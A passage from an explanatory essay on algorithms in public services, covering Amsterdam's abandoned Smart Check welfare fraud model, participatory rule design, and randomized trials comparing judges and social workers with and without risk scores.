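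It is harder to decide whether the panel should have the power to stop a project. A panel of 15 with a veto would decide for thousands of people who never chose it, but if the panel can only advise, officials can take the comments they like and ignore the rest. An agency could instead require the elected council to debate and vote on any panel objection to the whole project before the system handles a live case.

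The agency should answer every objection in writing. The municipality of Haarlem did this in *Reactie college op advies Participatieraad*, which sets out its participation council's advice on help for people in debt and responds point by point, though the advice did not concern algorithms. Rotterdam has had a standing advisory council on algorithms since August 2022. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024) reports on the advisory council's work to the elected council, so the advice reaches people outside the department that asked for it.

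A useful answer to an objection gives a reason the objector can check. Suppose applicants in the hypothetical city object to counting jail bookings, but the city wants to keep counting them. The city could report that the top hundred names include 55 people in need when bookings are counted and 53 when they aren't, and name the official who judged that difference large enough to outweigh the objection. The applicants might still disagree, but they would know the city's reason, and a later official could reopen the question if the difference shrank.

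### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted widely on a model for screening welfare applications, and then stopped the project after a live pilot. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger proportion of faulty applications, and it projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, stresses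 that Smart Check made no automatic decisions. One employee would check whether a flagged case deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefit claims, the total value of a person's assets, and the number of addresses on file. The register also lists income and housing situation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each input added to a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

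City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council's main objections were that treating year of birth and some other facts as signs of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using citizens' personal data without transparency or democratic control. The council also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

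The city adopted part of this advice but refused to stop. It removed age and other potentially discriminatory inputs, used fewer inputs overall, and took more care to show that it was handling personal data responsibly. To answer the objection about proportion, the city would have needed to show how many faulty applications the model would catch that caseworkers missed. By the council's figure, about 30 in 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and caseworkers already find some of those.

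### The bias tests

The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases with no consequences for the applicants, so the city learned whether each flag was right before the model could harm anyone.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city's first model flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Whether this counts as bias against non-Dutch people depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch (40 per cent against 33 per cent).

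The two measures are tied together. Let *s* be the share of a group that the model flags and *d* the share of those flags that are wrong. The share of the whole group that it flags wrongly is then

*w* = *s* × *d*.

If the model keeps flagging 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants, *w* can fall to 13.7 per cent only if *d* falls to 26 per cent. A flag against a Dutch applicant would then be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so equalising the first measure widens the gap on the second. Amsterdam chose to equalise *w* because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That value judgement is defensible, and people who face investigation have as much right to make it as data scientists.

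To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the records hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. In a standard version of the method, each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so each group counts as having 50 applicants who deserved investigation. The cases that did not deserve investigation get the opposite adjustment. A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of a faulty application.

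In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, because the city had corrected only for nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that even the correction for nationality might leave migrant women worse off than migrants in general.

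### The live pilot

When the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023 (the published accounts disagree about the months), the direction of the bias reversed.

| Who screened the applications | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30 per cent | Men, by 14 per cent |
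| Reweighted model, in tests | Neither | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 per cent |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations and hardly changed the chance that an investigation would find something. One likely reason is that more than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A cutoff of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it, but that would not have explained the new bias.

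The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It gives no figures for this, so it is harder to check than the Lighthouse Reports account, which used counts broken down by group. Neither account gives a clean comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports explains that the city could no longer make one because the model had replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

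The word "inconclusive" may still be fair. Suppose 800 of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a rate 22 per cent higher. The plausible range for the difference would run from about minus 1 to plus 5 percentage points, so chance could have produced it. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups. A larger pilot would have given a clearer answer, but it would also have exposed more people to a model that nobody could vouch for.

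Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for the consulting firm Deloitte.

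### Did the consultation fail or work?

The consultation improved the model's inputs, because the Participation Council identified some that it considered discriminatory and the developers removed them. The council's wider warning also proved sound. The city eventually stopped the project because it could not rule out discrimination. openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial to the algorithm's development, which seems right for the inputs.

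But the Participation Council could not make the city answer its main objection, which was to the project itself. The city stopped the project 20 months after the Participation Council told it to, and only after using the model on real applicants. Elected city council members learned of the project in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the city was informing the city council rather than asking it to decide. If the Participation Council's advice had triggered a vote in March 2022, elected members would have had to say whether they wanted risk scores for welfare applicants before the city did most of the work.

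De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would have accepted any version. He may be right, but a group that rejects every version objects to the purpose, and better inputs can't resolve that objection. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind living costs and the burden on recipients of documenting every change in their circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to help but had never applied.

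Stopping the project earlier would also have had a drawback, because the city learned from it that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city has now gone back to relying on those caseworkers, which makes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, uncomfortable because the old process is biased too. Van der Vliet says recipients had always called that process discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their account in June 2025.

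### Letting participants write the rule

Participants can have more control than the Participation Council had. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Psomas and Procaccia (2019) describe a method that builds an allocation rule directly from people's stated preferences. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity that sends donated food to organisations that can use it. Three employees, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers took part in the stage that collected preferences.

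Participants compared possible destinations for a donation, and the researchers used their choices to fit a model of each person's priorities. In a simple version, the value that a person places on option *x* is

*U*(*x*) = *β* · *x* + *ε*,

where *x* lists the facts about the option, *β* the weight this person gives to each fact, and *ε* the inconsistency in human choices. Suppose a volunteer's choices imply that she takes off one point for every ten minutes of driving and adds two points for a poor neighbourhood. A food pantry 30 minutes away in a poor area scores minus 1, and so does one 10 minutes away in a better-off area. The model predicts that she would choose each of them half the time.

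When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the destinations, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three destinations, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. If three models rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. The system recommends B, although three of the five models put A first and a majority vote would have chosen it. Whoever picks the voting rule therefore influences where the food goes.

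Participants in Lee and colleagues' study felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part improved their view of the procedure's fairness. The process also exposed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions, and the resulting rule distributed food more fairly. The fairer distribution is encouraging, but a charity might gain as much from any explicit rule that replaced its staff's habits, whoever wrote it. Sending food to the wrong place also does much less harm than wrongly investigating someone for fraud.

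People can express only the preferences that someone asks about. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* raises this objection using the example of school assignment. A parent can rank the schools on a form but can't use it to say that the city should improve the worst ones. The paper argues that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice, and that they need to be combined with fuller kinds of democratic participation. Van der Vliet's complaints about living costs and paperwork would not have fitted into a comparison of two applicants either.

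### Three objections to consulting

Critics point out that advisory panels are rarely representative. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and a panel of 15 can't reflect them all. People with time for meetings may also differ from those who work irregular hours or avoid officials. Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Clients or representatives of their organisations must hold at least six of the twelve seats on the newer advisory council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

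How representative a panel needs to be depends on what the agency wants to learn. Even an unrepresentative panel can find faults. For example, one person with irregular pay could have explained why averaging her income would produce a false debt, even if nobody else on the panel shared her experience. But to find out how many claimants would accept more errors in return for a faster decision, the agency needs to survey a representative sample.

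Consultation can also lend approval to a plan that officials have already settled. They may list the meetings they held and leave out what people told them. The risk is greatest when the agency consults people late and asks only about details. Written answers help, as does letting the panel publish its own advice. Because the Participation Council opposed Smart Check in a letter, Amsterdam could not plausibly present the council as a supporter. People who are left out will still have objections, and some will raise them in court. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of systems that organisations abandoned, includes a model that Idaho used to set budgets for disabled people's care at home. A lawsuit forced the state to reveal how the model worked, and the court held that it was arbitrary and unconstitutional.

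Participants will also disagree. Recipients and non-recipients disagreed in the welfare surveys, and the food charity's volunteers might care more about driving time than the organisations waiting for food do. No voting rule settles such disagreements neutrally, as the example with A and B illustrates. An agency still benefits from knowing about them before it sets the weights, because it can then send the choice to elected members, with each group's reasons attached, instead of leaving a developer to make it without anyone noticing.

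The case for consultation rests more on these arguments than on measured results. None of the studies described here compares outcomes for applicants under a system designed with consultation and a similar one designed without it. Saxena and Kuo and their colleagues recorded problems and ideas, and the welfare surveys measured attitudes. The food charity study comes closest to testing results, but it involved one organisation and 23 people. Amsterdam's project is documented in detail, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that independent scrutiny of such efforts is rare.

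An agency could fill part of this gap with little effort by keeping a list of the changes participants asked for, running the old and new versions of the model on the same past cases, and seeing who moves above or below the cutoff. For example, Amsterdam could have put year of birth back into a test copy of Smart Check and counted how many more young or old applicants it would have wrongly flagged.

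## Testing whether a person with the algorithm does better than either alone

Amsterdam never got a clean comparison between Smart Check and its caseworkers. An agency deciding how to use a score would ideally compare three arrangements on similar cases: staff alone, staff with the score, and the score alone. The law often rules out using the score alone, and researchers have rarely compared even the other two on real cases. Two American trials did, one in a Wisconsin court and one in a Colorado child protection agency, and their results differed.

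### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

Developers usually report how well a tool predicts an event. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate this from whether the tool predicts better than an unaided judge and whether judges decide differently once they have it. A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the next.

Suppose a caseworker and a score are each right about 80 of 100 applicants. If they are wrong about the same 20, showing her the score can't help. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree on 40 applicants, and one of them is right each time. With the same score, she would get all 100 right if she switched to its answer only when it was right, and 60 if she switched only when it was wrong.

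A useless tool can also have high accuracy. If fewer than 5 in 100 defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

### What selective labels hide

Selective labels, which complicated the comparison of New York's bail judges with a model, also make it impossible to count one judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 750 and sets cash bail for 250. The records show that 150 of the 750 missed court. They don't show how many of the 250 would have turned up if released, so she may have set bail unnecessarily for none of them or for all 250. Her mistakes could total anywhere from 150 to 400.

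An analyst who fills the gap by assuming that the 250 would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts may overrate a model relative to the judge. The judge may have set bail because of something outside the file, such as a defendant's remark that he planned to leave the state. The analyst would then count some of the judge's best-informed decisions as mistakes.

### What random assignment cancels

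*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to compare a judge's mistakes with and without a score, even though the total number of mistakes can't be observed. The judge sees the score only in randomly selected cases. The judge still makes every decision, so a court can run the test even where the law forbids automated decisions.

A decision counts as a mistake if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or sets bail for someone who would have behaved well on release. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each arm of a trial.

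| Defendants | Without the score | With the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released, and came to court | 600 | 620 |
| Released, and missed court | 150 | 145 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 235 |

Let *N* be the number of defendants in each arm who would come to court if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance. Without the score, the judge released 600 of these people, so she set bail unnecessarily for the other *N* − 600. With the score, she did so for *N* − 620. The change is

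(*N* − 620) − (*N* − 600) = −20,

and *N* has dropped out. She also released five fewer people who missed court. The score therefore prevented 25 mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the court can't tell whether the total fell from 250 to 225 or from 350 to 325.

The general formula also allows for one kind of mistake being worse than the other. Let *Z* be 1 if the judge sees the score, *D* be 1 if she sets bail, and *Y* be 1 if the defendant misbehaves. Let *ℓ* be how bad an unnecessary bail is, compared with releasing someone who misbehaves. The change in weighted mistakes is

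[P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 0 | *Z* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 0 | *Z* = 0)] − *ℓ* [P(*Y* = 0, *D* = 0 | *Z* = 1) − P(*Y* = 0, *D* = 0 | *Z* = 0)].

All four probabilities concern released defendants (*D* = 0), whose behaviour the court can observe. With *ℓ* = 1, the example gives −0.005 − 0.020 = −0.025.

The result depends on two conditions besides random assignment. First, the score must affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If she tells a defendant that the algorithm rated him likely to flee, he may behave differently whatever she decides. Second, the scores she sees must not change how she decides later cases, or her decisions without a score would not be unaided. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first-arrest cases to make this condition more plausible.

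Their definition of a mistake also has a drawback, which they acknowledge. It depends only on what a defendant would do if released, so if he would miss court with or without bail, bail counts as the correct decision even though it achieves nothing. This is again the difference between need and benefit, and measuring the benefit of bail would take stronger assumptions.

### Bounds for the score alone

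A trial of this kind has no arm in which decisions follow the score alone. Analysts can still work out much of what would have happened in such an arm, because they know what the tool would have recommended in every case. When the judge and the tool agree, they make the same mistakes, which cancel out of the comparison. If the tool recommends bail but the judge releases the defendant, the records show which was right.

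In the remaining cases, the tool would have released the defendant but the judge set bail. The analyst can compare the judge and the tool twice, first assuming that all these defendants would have behaved well, then assuming that none would have. The true difference between the judge and the tool lies between the two results, and the range is narrow if there are few such cases. If both results favour the same one, the analyst can tell which did better without knowing how these defendants would have behaved.

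### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either releases the defendant on a signature, with no deposit, or sets cash bail. Some defendants pay the bail and are released. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces one score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation.

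The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge usually agreed with the recommendation, and somewhat more often after seeing it.

| Share of cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both favour release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favour cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge releases, tool recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge sets bail, tool recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

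The judge followed the tool more often, with disagreement between them falling from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent of cases, a statistically significant drop. But the judge's rate of mistakes did not change significantly for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime, and the estimates were fairly precise. On this measure, the changed decisions seem to have done about as much harm as good.

The recommendation alone would have led to many more unnecessary bails than the judge set. For violent crime, its overall rate of mistakes was also significantly higher. (Ben-Michael and colleagues claim the same for missed court dates in their introduction, but their detailed results don't bear this out.)

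A rough calculation shows how the bounds can establish this. About 5 per cent of defendants in the sample were later involved in new violent crime. Suppose that rate also held among the 20.7 per cent of cases in which the unaided judge released someone and the tool recommended bail. The tool would then have been wrong in 19.7 per cent of all cases and right in 1.0 per cent, putting it 18.6 percentage points behind the judge. Even if the tool was right in all of the 9.4 per cent of cases in which it would have released someone and the judge did not, it would still be about 9 points behind.

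The tool may still rank defendants well. It recommended bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge set it in 25 per cent. Because violent crime is so rare, anyone who recommends bail that often will usually be wrong by this measure. A court could raise the cutoff until the tool recommended bail only as often as the judge set it, which might change the result of the comparison.

The result also depends on how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the unaided judge over the tool if an unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favoured the judge if an unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. The evidence did not favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

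Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for defendants whose scores the judge should see. Under their best rule for predicting new crime, the judge would see the scores only when those for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule would have cut mistakes by only about one percentage point.

These were interim data from around 40 per cent of the trial's cases. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, also point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. A judge with different habits might have used the score better or worse.

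### The language model test

The same method can evaluate any rule that analysts can apply to the old cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model. They gave Llama 3, an openly available model from 2024, the facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses and asked it to act as a Dane County judge. It recommended unnecessary bail in many more cases than the judge did and made more mistakes overall.

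This result is dated because much stronger models have replaced Llama 3. The prompt also told the model to set bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that threshold, so the model's harshness may partly reflect a cutoff that nobody chose. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss language models as a possible tool for courts, mainly because the models could read clinical reports and other free text. A court considering a current model could test it on past cases from a trial like this one before any judge saw its advice, though the model would have an unfair advantage if its training data included the outcomes.

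### The Colorado child protection trial

Grimon and Mills got more encouraging results from their trial, which covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone reports a child to the county's hotline, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report on the next weekday morning and decides whether to send an investigator. The team decided to send one for about 30 per cent of the children in the trial.

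The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 records, each covering one child in one report. It relied mostly on the household's earlier contact with child protection and did not use race, ethnicity or disability.

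The score also left out the new allegation, which the team heard read aloud. The team could look up other records, including those of contact with the criminal justice system. Workers could already find nearly everything the score used, but they had to piece it together themselves.

The trial randomly assigned households to have a score available or not, and a household kept its assignment if it was reported again. Teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they mentioned it in their notes for at least 73 per cent of the children who had one available. The trial therefore measured the effect of making a score available, which is what an agency has to decide on.

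Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency investigates, so the researchers could compare injuries among all the children in each group. This avoids the problem of selective labels and also reflects any good the investigations did, which the Dane County measure leaves out.

Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into a harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). That effect is about a ninth of the gap between children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial and other children, with the foster care group scoring 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index.

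Both results are statistically fragile. The fall in injuries has a *p*-value of 0.068, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 15 trials. The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them into an index. Several other ways of building the index gave similar results, while a simple count of the visits fell by 13 per cent with a *p*-value of 0.100. All six outcomes improved, which is somewhat reassuring, but they overlap, so they aren't six separate tests.

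### Different investigations, not more of them

Teams with scores investigated no more often than teams without them. They also investigated no more of the high-scoring children, which is odd if the score helped by identifying the children most at risk.

Grimon and Mills found that teams with the scores and teams without them chose different children to investigate at a given score. Random assignment gave the two groups of children the same average risk of harm at the start. Among the children the teams did not investigate, those in the group with scores later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower. No investigator had visited either set of children, so the teams with scores were probably better at choosing the safer children to leave out. The investigations also suggest that these teams chose better, since investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited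 in the group with scores, compared with 6 per cent in the other group.

The most likely explanation is that the score saved the teams some work by condensing the family's history into a number, which let them spend more of the meeting on the new allegation. In their notes, the teams mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

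Opening the tool might have reminded workers to think about family history, whatever score it showed, and Grimon and Mills can't rule this out. But for about 11 per cent of the children in the group with scores, workers tried to look up the score and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared no better than children in the group without scores, which suggests the score itself mattered, although the comparison involves few children.

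### Was the team better than the score alone?

The law required investigations of some reports and forbade them for others, whatever the score, so the researchers couldn't use the score alone to choose which reports to investigate. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They started with the children whose teams had no score and sorted them into four groups.

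| Team without a score | Rule based on the score alone | How the researchers estimated harm under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated | Investigate | The harm hospitals recorded |
| Did not investigate | Don't investigate | The harm hospitals recorded |
| Investigated | Don't investigate | The harm hospitals recorded, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Did not investigate | Investigate | The harm hospitals recorded, less an assumed benefit from investigation |

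The third row favours the algorithm because it assumes that children lose nothing when the rule skips them, even if the investigation they actually received kept them safe. The fourth row depends on how much an investigation helps, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values.

For realistic benefits of investigation, the teams with scores did slightly better than even this favourable version of the algorithm, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the algorithm outperformed either alone. The trial supports their claim that teams did better with the score than without it. The real algorithm would probably do worse than its best case, which is some reason to think the teams would outperform it too, but the trial doesn't rule out that the score alone would have done as well.

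A less drastic option would be to require an investigation for the very highest scores. When teams couldn't see the score, children who scored 20 but weren't investigated had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, harm in the same group was only 0.1 above average. Teams using the score had apparently already found most of the children such a rule would catch.

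### Who was left out

The researchers analysed 4,681 of the 6,852 children who first received a score during the trial. They excluded 836 children who had not gone to an ordinary team meeting, the largest group, along with 603 who lived with someone already in the trial and 251 who had appeared in the pilot. They excluded the rest because the random assignment had gone wrong or might have. For 238 of these children, a software problem had overwritten their original status.

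Most of these exclusions are sensible. A household can't serve as a fair comparison if its team saw a sibling's score the month before. But the researchers made some of the choices late. An earlier draft included 544 children whose reports went to overflow teams, which didn't use the tool. Dropping them is reasonable if the availability of a score didn't affect which reports went to those teams. But when a main result has a *p*-value of 0.046, readers should want to know how it changes under other defensible choices.

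The trial also leaves out some of the most urgent reports. The state's system took a night to produce a score, so children whom the hotline sent straight to an investigator never received one. The findings apply to reports that can wait until the next morning.

### Black children in the trial

Only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. If this is right, the score corrected a serious disparity by showing teams that many of these children had an unremarkable history.

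The groups are very small, though. Dividing the 170 children by level of risk and by whether a score was available leaves 23 in the smallest group. One decision changes the investigation rate in a group that size by more than four percentage points, and the margin of error can reach 20 points either way. The researchers found no sign that Black children with low scores came to more harm when teams investigated fewer of them, but with so few children they could easily have missed an increase.

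Differences in harm between groups also narrowed by an estimated 50 to 80 per cent for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children. None of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command.

Using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without it. A family with a long record of contact with public agencies tends to score high even if the new report is trivial, and the teams could take that into account.

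### Would it work elsewhere?

The county's population is about 92 per cent white, and its median household income is roughly 15 per cent above the national figure. Its agency investigates 30 per cent of reports, compared with about half nationally. An agency that investigates most reports has less to gain from choosing better among them.

The workers also had unusually good conditions for using a score. They decided in groups, and before the trial they had practised on examples in which the score should not determine the decision. In one, a child had no previous contact with the agency, but the caller made a clear allegation of sexual abuse. In another, a child had a long history, but the new report didn't describe anything that legally counts as abuse or neglect. The trial's results may not apply to a county that buys the software but skips the training.

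Grimon and Mills mention one similar trial, in which Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a comparable tool in another agency. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was disrupted by the pandemic and too small to detect effects on what happened to the children afterwards. The Colorado result therefore still needs a proper replication.

### When a combination can beat both parts

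A simple calculation shows what a person must be able to do for the combination to work. Take only the cases in which she and the algorithm would disagree, and let *a* be the share in which the algorithm is right. Once she sees the score, she gives way in a share *h* of the cases where it is right and a share *k* of those where it is wrong. Suppose the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the score doesn't change her mind in cases where they already agreed. Her rate of mistakes on the disputed cases is then

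*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*k*.

Alone, she would be wrong in a share *a* of these cases, and the algorithm would be wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*. With the algorithm's advice, she does better than she would alone if *ah* > (1 − *a*)*k*, and better than the algorithm alone if *a*(1 − *h*) < (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*).

If she can't tell good advice from bad, *h* equals *k*. The first condition then requires *a* to be above one half and the second requires it to be below one half, so she can't beat both. However often she follows the algorithm, the result is an average of her own performance and the algorithm's. Complementarity requires her to follow the algorithm more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

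A person who has some ability to tell when the algorithm is right may still do worse than the algorithm alone. Suppose they disagree in 200 cases, and she follows the algorithm in 60 per cent of those where it is right and 20 per cent of those where it is wrong. If each is right in 100 cases, she makes 60 mistakes with the algorithm's advice, while either alone would make 100. If the algorithm is right in 140, she makes 68 mistakes with its advice, far fewer than the 140 she would make alone but more than the algorithm's 60.

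Laboratory experiments have produced this second pattern. In a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted defendants' behaviour better than people who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. An agency could therefore truthfully report that a tool had improved its staff's decisions without having shown that staff using the tool do better than the tool alone.

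*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, suggests where people are likely to tell good advice from bad. As Grimon and Mills summarise it, a combination is more likely to succeed where people are more expert at the task than the algorithm and know where their advantage lies. This doesn't imply that combinations usually succeed.

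The Colorado workers fit that description fairly well. They had the new allegation and knew that the score didn't include it. The developers couldn't have used the text of the allegation, because it never reached the state's servers, but the agency also chose to keep the score's inputs narrow. Grimon and Mills think this choice may have helped by reminding workers that the score covered only part of the case. This goes against the usual instinct to give an algorithm as much data as possible. An agency would need to weigh the loss of accuracy against the benefit of workers understanding what the score leaves out, and one trial isn't enough evidence to settle that tradeoff.

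The calculation also describes the Colorado trial less well because the teams didn't move towards the score. They seem to have used it to spend their time differently, so it may have improved decisions even when they never weighed it against their own view. This can only happen if the algorithm takes over work that people find slow, such as reading years of old reports, and they have enough time to use what they gain. A caseworker with five minutes per file probably wouldn't have enough time.

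A judge at a bail hearing also observes things that aren't in the tool's data, but these can mislead her as well as inform her. Before assuming that a judge with the tool will do better than either alone, an agency has to check that the extra information improves her decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's wider evidence from courts gives little reason to expect large gains. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 non-randomized studies found small reductions in both detention and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. However, it rated the evidence as weak, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The Dane County trial, which had a stronger design, found no improvement in decisions.

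The different results in Wisconsin and Colorado may not be due to the design of the tools, because the trials also differed in the kind of decision, the people, the outcome and the definition of success. The Wisconsin tool recommended a decision to a judge, while the Colorado tool gave a team a score and no recommendation. The trials do suggest which features other researchers should vary. For example, a trial that gave some teams a recommendation and others only a score would directly test the effect of including a recommendation.

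### A trial with a fixed number of places

The hypothetical city would have to adapt these designs, because it has only 100 flats. If it showed caseworkers the score for some applicants and not others, every extra flat for one group would mean one fewer for the other. It could instead divide the 1,000 applicants at random into two lists of 500, give each list 50 flats, and show caseworkers the scores for only one list.

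About 100 people on each list would end up in an emergency ward if they didn't get a flat. Suppose caseworkers give flats to 20 of them without the score and 28 with it. Among the 450 people on each list who don't get a flat, the city would then see 80 emergency admissions without the score and 72 with it. Because the number of flats is fixed, each extra flat that goes to someone in need is one fewer for someone who would have managed without it, so this count is enough to compare the two lists.

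The trial would be too small to reliably detect a real improvement of eight, because chance alone could easily shift the difference between the lists by 20 people in either direction. To have a good chance of detecting it, the city would need roughly 7,000 people without flats on each list, which is more than 15 years of applications. It could pool its trial with those of other cities if they all used the same score and recorded the same outcome.

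## How people follow and override algorithmic scores

When staff can override an algorithm, they may add more errors than they remove, even if they catch most of its mistakes. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong ones but also reverses 10 per cent of the 900 that were right. She leaves 40 errors in place and introduces 90, so the total rises from 100 to 130.

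To break even, she could reverse only 60 of the 900 correct recommendations, or 6.7 per cent. In general, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of the wrong ones that she corrects, and *r* the share of the right ones that she reverses. After her review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*,

which is lower than *e* only if

*r* < *ec* / (1 − *e*).

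This calculation treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place is three times as bad as reversing a right one, her 60 corrections make up for 180 needless reversals, and the break-even rate rises to 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, her reversals would then do more good than harm.

A more accurate algorithm is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If all errors are equally harmful and a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, overrides do more good than harm only when the reviewer is more than (1 − *e*) / *e* times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. That threshold is nine times when 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and 49 times when 2 per cent are.

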